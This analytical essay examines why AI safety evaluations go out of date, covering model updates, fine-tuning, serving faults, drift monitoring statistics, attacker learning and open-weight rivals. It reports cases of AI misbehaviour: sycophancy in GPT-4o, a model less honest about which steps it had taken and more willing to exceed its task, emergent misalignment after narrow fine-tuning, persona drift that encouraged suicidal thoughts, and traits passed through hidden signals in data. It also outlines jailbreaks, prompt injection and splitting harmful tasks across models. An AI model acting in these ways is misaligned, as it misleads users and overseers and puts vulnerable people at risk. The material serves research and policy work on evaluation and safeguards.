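An early study of this problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The researchers gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version usually ignored the instruction to reason step by step, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. It said that nearly 99% of the numbers were not prime. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved on the same questions from 49.6% to 76.2%.

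The researchers also gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems. In March, 52% of its answers ran and passed the tests without editing, compared with 10% in June. But the June version had added formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers were correct, compared with 52% of the March ones. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but most of its answers would no longer have worked for a company that fed them straight into other software.

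Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. In a reply, AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that its behaviour had changed but its ability had not. A model gets its abilities mainly from its long and expensive original training. Developers then regularly repeat a cheaper kind of training, which shapes how the model uses those abilities. The first version of the study had tested only primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", with neither really checking for divisors.

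That seems to conflict with the March version's 84% on the mixed set. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, and most random composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could probably identify those with small factors and guessed on the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study gave no evidence of lost ability, but many restrictions depend on how a model behaves. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. With a popular jailbreak, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%, and GPT-3.5's barely fell from 100%. Someone who had relied on GPT-3.5's refusals in March would have had to test again in June, even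 though GPT-4, from the same company, had become safer.

A small change in average accuracy can also hide many changed answers. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, with about 4% going the other way. A hospital that had tested the March version on its own staff's questions would have learned little from the small fall in the average about whether its results still held.

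New tests help only if they measure what has changed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model told users what they wanted to hear, which included validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattering them. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because of the good results. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

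None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might do, and sycophancy mostly harms the user. OpenAI also thinks several changes that had each looked good alone may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial with users then measured roughly what this training had encouraged, so its good result provided little independent evidence.

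In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October, after comparing it with the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the new model was less honest about which steps it had and hadn't taken. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that it was also more willing to go beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up when the work gets difficult. An earlier finding that a model stays within its authority can therefore become less reliable after an update that makes the model more persistent.

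### Instructions, tools and surrounding software

A system's behavior can change while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around Claude that made Claude Code, the company's programming tool, worse in spring 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On March 26, it tried to save users money by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions.

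Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks and found no decline. It then removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A difference of that size is easy to miss. If a system passes 80% of 500 test tasks, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, and when staff tested the public version, an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions.

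Changed instructions can also make a system offensive or dangerous. On July 7, 2025, an update to the code behind xAI's chatbot Grok restored old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. They stayed live for 16 hours, and xAI later apologised for what it called "horrific behavior", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that new instructions can alter an AI's behaviour quickly without a full update. A developer who re-evaluates only when the model gets a new version number would miss changes like these.

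Adding new tools is a bigger change than new wording, because the system can then act on a bad answer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. The attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code or leak private data. A company that tested only the chatbot has measured how often the attack works, but not how much harm it could do once the model has tools.

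### Faults in serving the model

Three faults degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to the infrastructure that runs the models. Starting on August 5, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

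Fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud platform were misrouted. An evaluation of Sonnet 4 could therefore have remained accurate for nearly everyone on one platform while a minority on another got a noticeably worse system. Testing the live service wouldn't necessarily have exposed the fault early, since 300 test requests in early August would have included only two or three misrouted ones. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which is one reason Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem users were reporting.

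In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for an error that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been masking another, deeper fault, which now sometimes produced completely wrong results. A restriction can likewise hold back problems other than the one it was imposed for, and the developer may discover them only by removing it.

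Anthropic described these as quality problems and reported no dangerous answers. But a refusal also depends on which words the system selects, so a developer shouldn't assume that a measured refusal rate still applies to the affected requests.

### Fine-tuning by customers

When a customer fine-tunes a model, the effects can spread far beyond the task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained only to write insecure code. The models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, and some claimed that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

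*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Before fine-tuning, none of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, 40.7% were misaligned, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to correct the model by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. The better of their two methods for honesty raised that score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of the model's answers to the first set of questions were still misaligned. Someone who checked only honesty would have concluded that the corrected model was better than the original.

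*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varied from one test question to another, so a short retest could easily include only questions on which the model still behaves well. The researchers could partly predict the score on each question from the model's internal response to it before fine-tuning. If this works for other models, it could help developers choose questions for a retest.

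Customers with good intentions can weaken safeguards too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe, possibly because safety training is brittle. One proposed remedy, SafeLoRA, compares a model before and after safety training to find the changes that made it safe, then keeps later fine-tuning close to the direction of those changes. It needs no extra data, but it needs the parameters of both versions, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

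Inspecting the customer's data is not an adequate substitute for testing the resulting model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters can remove openly harmful examples but miss the ordinary examples that erode safety. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that included a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a person inspecting them would have seen only numbers.

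For these reasons, the original developer's result about disposition doesn't carry over to a fine-tuned version. Classifiers that run outside the model may still work if they also cover the customer's version.

### Long conversations and stored memory

Most tests are shorter than many real conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined how three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, move away from the helpful assistant character they were trained to have. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity while it answered the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. They subtracted the model's average activity when it fully played a role from its average activity as the ordinary assistant. The difference gives a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which they could measure how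 far a model was from its usual character at any point in a conversation.

Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models in character, but conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, reliably moved them out of it. In a simulated conversation with a person in distress, Llama drifted further as the conversation went on and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping, which holds a model's activity along the axis within its normal range, lowered the rate of harmful or bizarre answers without reducing the models' abilities.

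The users in the distress experiment were simulated, and newer models may drift less from their character. Still, drift can be fast. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which copies of the older LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to each other. Passing single-question tests is therefore much stronger evidence for lifting a restriction on short, bounded tasks than for lifting one on emotional support or companionship. For those uses, testers need to run conversations as long as real ones.

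Stored memory can change how a system behaves in later conversations, so an earlier test result may no longer hold. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Two people with the same version of ChatGPT may in effect be using slightly different systems, and testers who start each test with an empty memory are evaluating a system that few regular users have. They could instead fill the memory with several months of invented conversations before testing.

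### Small losses that add up

If every change required a complete new evaluation, developers would stop improving their systems or stop evaluating them properly. A workable rule is that an earlier result still applies to an updated system if the change couldn't plausibly affect the claim that result supported, or if new tests show that the system is within a stated margin of the earlier version on every measure the claim relied on. The outcome of these tests depends heavily on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison.

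Suppose each update may be at most one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. Ten updates that are each exactly one point worse would all pass, for a total loss of ten points. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which a new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last approved one. When failure rates are small, losses can also compound. If each of ten updates lets through 10% more dangerous requests than the version before it, the last version lets through about 2.6 times as many as the original.

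*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied bio-creep in simulated diagnostic software. US regulators had until then approved only fixed algorithms, and were considering letting companies make updates without a separate review, under rules agreed in advance. The simulation scored each version on sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update qualified if tests showed it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

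The simulated company kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which one got worse. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, although each update alone looked like a reasonable exchange. When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, it approved about ten versions on average, including the original. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Out of 1,000 ill people, the final version would miss 285 instead of 212.

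Comparing every update with the original version prevented most of this loss, but it lets a company lose later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The rule that compared updates only with the original ended with a sensitivity of 74.9%, while the other rules that tested updates ended at about 80%.

Feng and colleagues therefore require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. With a one-point margin, the second of the ten updates above would fail because it is two points below the original. The software compares each update with the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. In the simulation with alternating losses, this approach held sensitivity at 77.8%.

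Repeated testing is also a problem, because each test has some chance of approving a bad update by luck. The researchers set an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new set of tests uses part of the budget, and the company gets that part back once the tests fall outside the window. In a more flexible version of the rule, a company also gains budget by producing a benchmark, an approved version that is demonstrably better than the previous benchmark. This lets companies that make real improvements have more updates tested.

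This caution delays good updates. When the simulated company proposed large improvements every time, average sensitivity over the period was about 75.5% under the stricter rules, compared with 79.0% when every update was approved immediately. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss of this kind, so they suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule deciding on updates in between. They assumed that the patient population stays the same, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) drops this assumption.

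An AI developer could apply the same method by keeping the version whose results justified lifting a restriction and comparing each later version with both it and the best version since. But this would catch only regressions that the tests measure, so the sycophantic GPT-4o would have passed because nobody was scoring sycophancy.

Running a new version in shadow, where it receives real inputs while the old version still makes the decisions, can reveal some problems that earlier tests didn't measure. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades. When the researchers installed every upgrade immediately, the share of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With staged checks that included a shadow run, there were no unsafe activations, but task success was 67.4% instead of 72.9%. The shadow runs revealed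 40% of regressions that tests in an isolated environment had missed. When the robot drifted after an upgrade, going back to the old version worked in 79.8% of cases. These figures come from a small simulation, but the failures are a reason to rehearse a rollback before relying on it.

### Detecting drift

Users often notice drift before the developer does, but they rarely have the data to prove it. One exception was Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account didn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she described were close to what the company had found. Such changes in working habits can appear well before there are enough serious failures to measure.

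A developer can also ask the live system the same questions every day and compare the answers. Some answers will change by chance, so the developer needs to know how much variation is normal. In the 2023 study, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions changed between March and June. When the researchers asked each version the same questions twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did, so the difference between versions was much too large to be chance.

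To detect a change in the rate of a rare failure, the developer has to check real interactions and count the failures. Suppose a system's failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. If people check 10,000 randomly chosen interactions in each period, they should expect an average of one failure per period before the change and five after it. Because the count varies by chance, the developer has to choose how many failures will trigger an alarm. A threshold of four catches the change about 74% of the time in the first period and 93% of the time within two. It also causes a false alarm in about 2% of periods, or roughly once a year if the periods are weeks. A threshold of three catches the change 88% of the time in the first period, but causes a false alarm in 8% of periods.

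Checking fewer interactions makes the alarm less reliable. With 1,000 checks per period, the expected number of failures is 0.1 before the change and 0.5 after it. Even if a single failure sets off the alarm, it detects the change in only 39% of the periods after it happens and gives a false alarm in almost 10% of the periods before.

To catch smaller changes, the developer should add up the failure counts over several periods. If the failure rate only doubles, an alarm set at four failures has a 14% chance of going off in any one period. Over ten periods, it has a 79% chance of going off at least once, but it would also have a 17% chance if nothing had changed. An alarm set at 17 total failures over the ten periods catches the doubling 78% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. The expected count should always come from the period when the system passed its evaluation. If the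 developer recalculates it after every period, it will rise as the system slowly gets worse, which hides the decline. The same thing happens when each new version of the system has to match only the previous one.

These figures assume that the checkers recognise every failure and choose interactions at random. If they check only interactions flagged by a classifier, a change in the classifier can look like a change in the system or hide a real one.

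### Monitoring after other restrictions end

When a developer lifts a restriction, use usually grows, and drift can then do more harm before anyone notices. At a million uses a day, the rise in the example above means 500 failures a day instead of 100. If the developer ends monitoring at the same time, it also loses its best chance of detecting them. The evaluation that justified lifting the restriction describes the system on one date, and the developer needs monitoring to tell whether the result still holds later.

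Requiring a person to approve every action delays users and takes a lot of labour, and a good record may justify ending it. People can still check a random sample of actions afterwards with a fraction of the labour, using a sample large enough to catch the smallest increase in failures that would change the decision. These checks do reduce users' privacy. Anthropic's engineers took longer to find the 2025 faults partly because the company's own rules limited their access to users' conversations, and few customers would want those rules abolished.

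Customers can avoid some drift by staying on one dated version of a model. This works only while the provider keeps that version available, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept versions available for just a few months. A fixed version can still have serving faults and drift in long conversations. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has the most control, since nobody else can update its copy, but it has to do all the monitoring itself.

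A developer has the strongest case for ending monitoring when failures do little harm and users will report them. People complained about Claude Code because they could tell it had become forgetful. But users may give a flattering chatbot a thumbs-up, and someone who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has good reason not to report it. The developer should keep monitoring for those risks as long as the system is in use.

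## How changes in users, attackers and other AI systems alter the answer

A hospital that runs one fixed version of a model on its own computers has ruled out most changes to the system itself, but the model can still start making more mistakes if the hospital begins treating different patients. An evaluation describes how a system performed with particular users, attackers and tools, at a time when rival systems had particular capabilities. A change in any of these can make an earlier finding of safety unreliable. It can also make a restriction pointless, even if the system is as dangerous as before.

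### Different users and cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, whose records software many US hospitals use, offers a model that alerts staff to patients at risk. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

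Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside studies have measured AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from the researchers' methods, since evaluating only a patient's highest score can give a different result from evaluating the full series of scores.

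Accuracy can also fall at a hospital that already uses the model. In April 2020, the Michigan hospital switched the model off because COVID-19 had changed its patients so much that the model kept raising false alarms, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Clinical prediction tools are often less accurate in new settings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic tools, which predict outcomes such as sepsis, readmissions and missed appointments, and found that accuracy in real use varied widely and was lower than Epic had reported. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* lists another team's model whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 on outside patients because the mix of cases differed.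 The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found large differences between institutions and many false alerts, and recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

A warning system can become less useful when the condition it detects becomes rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a system catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have sepsis, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of the alerts are correct. If only 20 have sepsis, it raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and the share falls to 14%. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests has the same problem. When a developer admits a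 large group of mostly harmless users, a larger share of the classifier's warnings will be false, which may be a good reason to make it less strict.

New users can make a general-purpose system more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 100 of every million conversations about programming and in 2,000 of every million with people in distress. If 1% of its conversations are with people in distress and the rest are about programming, the overall rate is about 119 per million (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 2,000). If the share with people in distress grows to 20%, the rate is 480 per million, about four times as high. A developer that has measured each group separately can recalculate the rate whenever the mix changes. It can't do this for a group that was missing from the tests, and such groups often arrive when the developer lifts a restriction on who can use the system.

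### Attackers who learn

The UK's AI Security Institute judges safeguards partly by how long its own experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, the later model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same change as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Still, the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

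The 40-fold figure compares two models with different safeguards, so it measures progress by defenders, not how well one unchanged safeguard holds up as attackers learn. An unchanged safeguard probably becomes less effective over time. Jailbreaks spread once someone shares them, and finding new ones may no longer take much expert time, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

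In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, close to the "several hours" in the December report. The tests involved different systems and perhaps different kinds of request, so they may not be comparable, but they give no sign that the leading safeguards had become much harder to break in the meantime. Needing six hours of expert work will deter a casual user, but a criminal group can easily put in that much effort.

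The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Fable 5's bounty programme went 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, which by the rule of three is consistent with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours. If users of the released model spend 1,000 hours a week trying, they could find up to three a week, or up to 30 if those hours grow tenfold. These figures assume a steady rate, but the rate could fall as the easy jailbreaks run out or rise as attackers learn from each other.

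Attackers can also gain skill from other AI systems. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied security fixes for Firefox that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Outside the laboratory, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents at work in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An evaluation of any AI system would now be out of date if it assumed that few people could attack a flaw within days of its repair.

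A developer that runs its own service can respond to new attacks with new safeguards, and a large improvement may justify giving access to people whom the old safeguards were too weak to cover. To judge when wider access is justified, and when it no longer is, the developer needs a record of who attacked the safeguards, when, and how many hours of attack the safeguards withstood.

### Better ways of drawing out ability

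People learn to get more out of a model as they use it. They write better prompts, give it better tools, and run it in software, often called a scaffold or harness, that divides a long job into steps and lets the model check its work. A finding that the model can't do something may therefore stop being true even if no one retrains the model.

A larger computing budget alone can make a model more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking ability as a time horizon, meaning how long the tasks a model can handle would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that the best models' horizon doubles every 5.7 months, so the gain from the extra tokens was equivalent to about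 ten months of progress (10.5 ÷ 3.1 is about 3.4, or 1.76 doublings). AISI similarly found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the ability its tests measure and the difficulty of the tasks that agents solve.

The harness, the software that directs a model, can matter more than the choice of model. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the biggest differences in his company's tests were between a model given only a prompt and a model in a harness that directed it to the parts of a program worth attacking. Testing a model with last year's harness may therefore measure its abilities less accurately than testing a slightly different model with this year's harness.

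Falling prices also let attackers make more attempts. The UK institute ran a simulated attack on a corporate network with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. At list prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that made less progress. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. A model that succeeded at a smaller task 5% of the time would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 independent attempts. Evaluators who give each task only a few attempts could report such a model as nearly harmless.

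OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing with the best scaffolds available and watching for better methods afterwards. In its framework, it promises to reassess evaluations "as needed" but doesn't name an event that would require it to do so. A more definite rule would be to rerun the tests for every model still in use whenever a new harness raises a current model's scores by some stated amount. If an old model still fails with five times the budget and much better tools, the claim that it lacks the ability is stronger than it was at release, and a restriction the developer kept as a precaution may no longer be necessary.

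### The argument from what is already available

A restriction can also lose its purpose because of what other developers do. The argument has four premises:

1. Another system is equally good at the dangerous task.
2. The people whom the restriction keeps out can get that system and use it, and its safeguards won't stop them.
3. The restriction therefore prevents little harm.
4. It still costs legitimate users something.

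A restriction should be lifted if other models can already do what it prevents. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it pointed out that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In the same month, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applied the argument to Mythos, saying that freely available models had caught up.

The first premise is an empirical claim that was premature in June. AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined GLM-5.2, which came out that month. On 70 short hacking tasks, the model did about as well as closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) released four months earlier. In the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The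 institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed but not closed. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Mythos had stood out for its ability to turn flaws into working exploits, and Dennison said in July that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August, could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability by the research group Epoch AI. Counting back from August gives January or February,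 before Mythos Preview appeared. These findings can both be true, because a model can trail on an index while already having the one ability that a restriction was meant to withhold.

For the same reason, the lag of open-weight models in general ability is a poor guide to their lag in a specific ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, noticeably less than the lag in hacking. The UK institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so a developer that wants to relax a restriction on biology needs a comparison of models' abilities in biology.

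The second premise is easier to defend, at least for safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that never worked on the protected Claude models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

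An open-weight model can be free to download but too large for most people to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model whose parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists a configuration that needs at least 64 specialised chips, and calls the model open but not runnable by most who hold it. Models small enough for a single chip score much lower. These hardware requirements only partly weaken the claim that "anyone" can have the ability, because hosting companies rent out the large models cheaply. An attacker who fears a host's records and bans can look for a careless host or, with enough money, rent the chips directly.

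### Why small additions matter

A developer can measure its own system's contribution accurately and still miss the combined effect of all releases. Suppose each new release suits 2% of the would-be attackers who have not yet found a usable system, perhaps because it is cheaper or works better in their language. Each developer can truthfully report that it added almost nothing, but after 20 releases about a third of the original group have a system they can use (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33).

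Developers can also justify relaxing safeguards by citing each other. One company relaxes a safeguard because a rival's model is available without it, and the rival then cites the first company when it relaxes a different one. Neither has to show that the original level of risk was acceptable. Comparing risk with its level on a fixed date would prevent this, much as comparing every update with the original version catches a slow decline in a single system.

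The argument also leaves out the value of delay. In the months before GLM-5.3, the organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By the time the ability spread, defenders had had a chance to make repairs. With a lag of six or seven months, the argument also rarely applies to the newest models. In December 2026 it might justify relaxing a restriction on a model from the spring, but it would give little reason to relax one on a model from November.

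OpenAI's rule for lowering its safeguards after a rival's release answers some of these objections because it requires that overall risk not meaningfully rise. To avoid a race to the bottom, the company must also share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival. But this requirement only keeps OpenAI from being the least careful developer. If every company adopted the rule, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework had singled out this clause.

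A rival's release can also count in a less visible way, because OpenAI's advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in every decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't specify whether this baseline risk could change a decision without the public notice that the explicit rule requires.

Both provisions come from the April 2025 edition and may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it placed Astra at that level on September 1, apparently before finishing the rewrite. The new edition's treatment of rivals will also matter commercially. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI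 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% of computing power, a burden that competitors without such safeguards avoid.

### One release, two opposite conclusions

A rival's release doesn't always favour looser rules, because it weakens the case only for blocking what the rival's model can do. Since September, Anthropic has let everyone use Fable to look for flaws in source code, but has blocked requests to write exploits. Attackers can now get exploits from GLM-5.3, a rival model, so for exploits that model can write, Anthropic's block mainly hinders security teams that follow the rules. This is a reason to lift part of the block, or at least to exempt more people from it.

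But GLM-5.3 also makes it more dangerous to let everyone use Fable to search for flaws. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone can split a harmful task between two models, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the more capable one and the openly harmful parts to one that doesn't refuse. Someone could use Fable to find a flaw that GLM-5.3 would miss, then have GLM-5.3 write the attack. Letting everyone search for flaws was safer when few people could exploit what they found, so GLM-5.3 is also a reason to restore some limits on searching.

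Which reason is stronger depends on whether attackers are short of software flaws or of the ability to exploit them. If they already have more unrepaired flaws than they can use, better searching adds little danger and helps defenders more. If exploits have become easy to produce and new flaws are scarce, it makes more sense to restrict searching, perhaps by requiring users to show that they own or maintain the code. Anthropic could get some evidence by giving Fable and GLM-5.3 the same software to examine and counting the serious flaws that only Fable finds.

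## Temporary clearance, renewal and withdrawal

GLM-5.3 gave Anthropic reason to loosen one of Fable's restrictions and tighten another, and the next open-weight model may again change which restrictions are justified. A developer that expects its decision to go out of date can grant a clearance instead of lifting a restriction permanently. A clearance is permission to use the system without the restriction, and the developer decides in advance how that permission will end.

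### Three kinds of clearance

A lapsing clearance ends on a set date unless someone renews it. A conditional clearance lasts only while its conditions hold, for example that the system still runs the tested model version and has no new tools. A standing clearance lasts until someone withdraws it. A driving licence has features of all three: it expires after some years, it may require the driver to wear glasses, and a court can take it away.

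Lapsing, standing and conditional clearances differ most in what happens if nobody acts. When a lapsing clearance runs out, the restriction returns, and whoever wants it lifted again has to produce new evidence. Under a standing clearance, the restriction stays lifted, and anyone who suspects a problem has to persuade someone to act. In principle, a conditional clearance ends automatically when its conditions are no longer met, but in practice this happens only if someone is checking them.

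| Clearance | Kind of drift it suits | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsing | Slow changes that are hard to see | Attackers learn, harnesses improve, the mix of users shifts | Renewal is expensive and can become a formality |
| Conditional | Events that someone can name in advance | A new model version, a new tool, a new group of users | It misses changes that nobody thought to list |
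| Standing | Sudden, visible problems that do little harm before someone reacts | A burst of complaints about quality | Nobody has to look for a slow decline |

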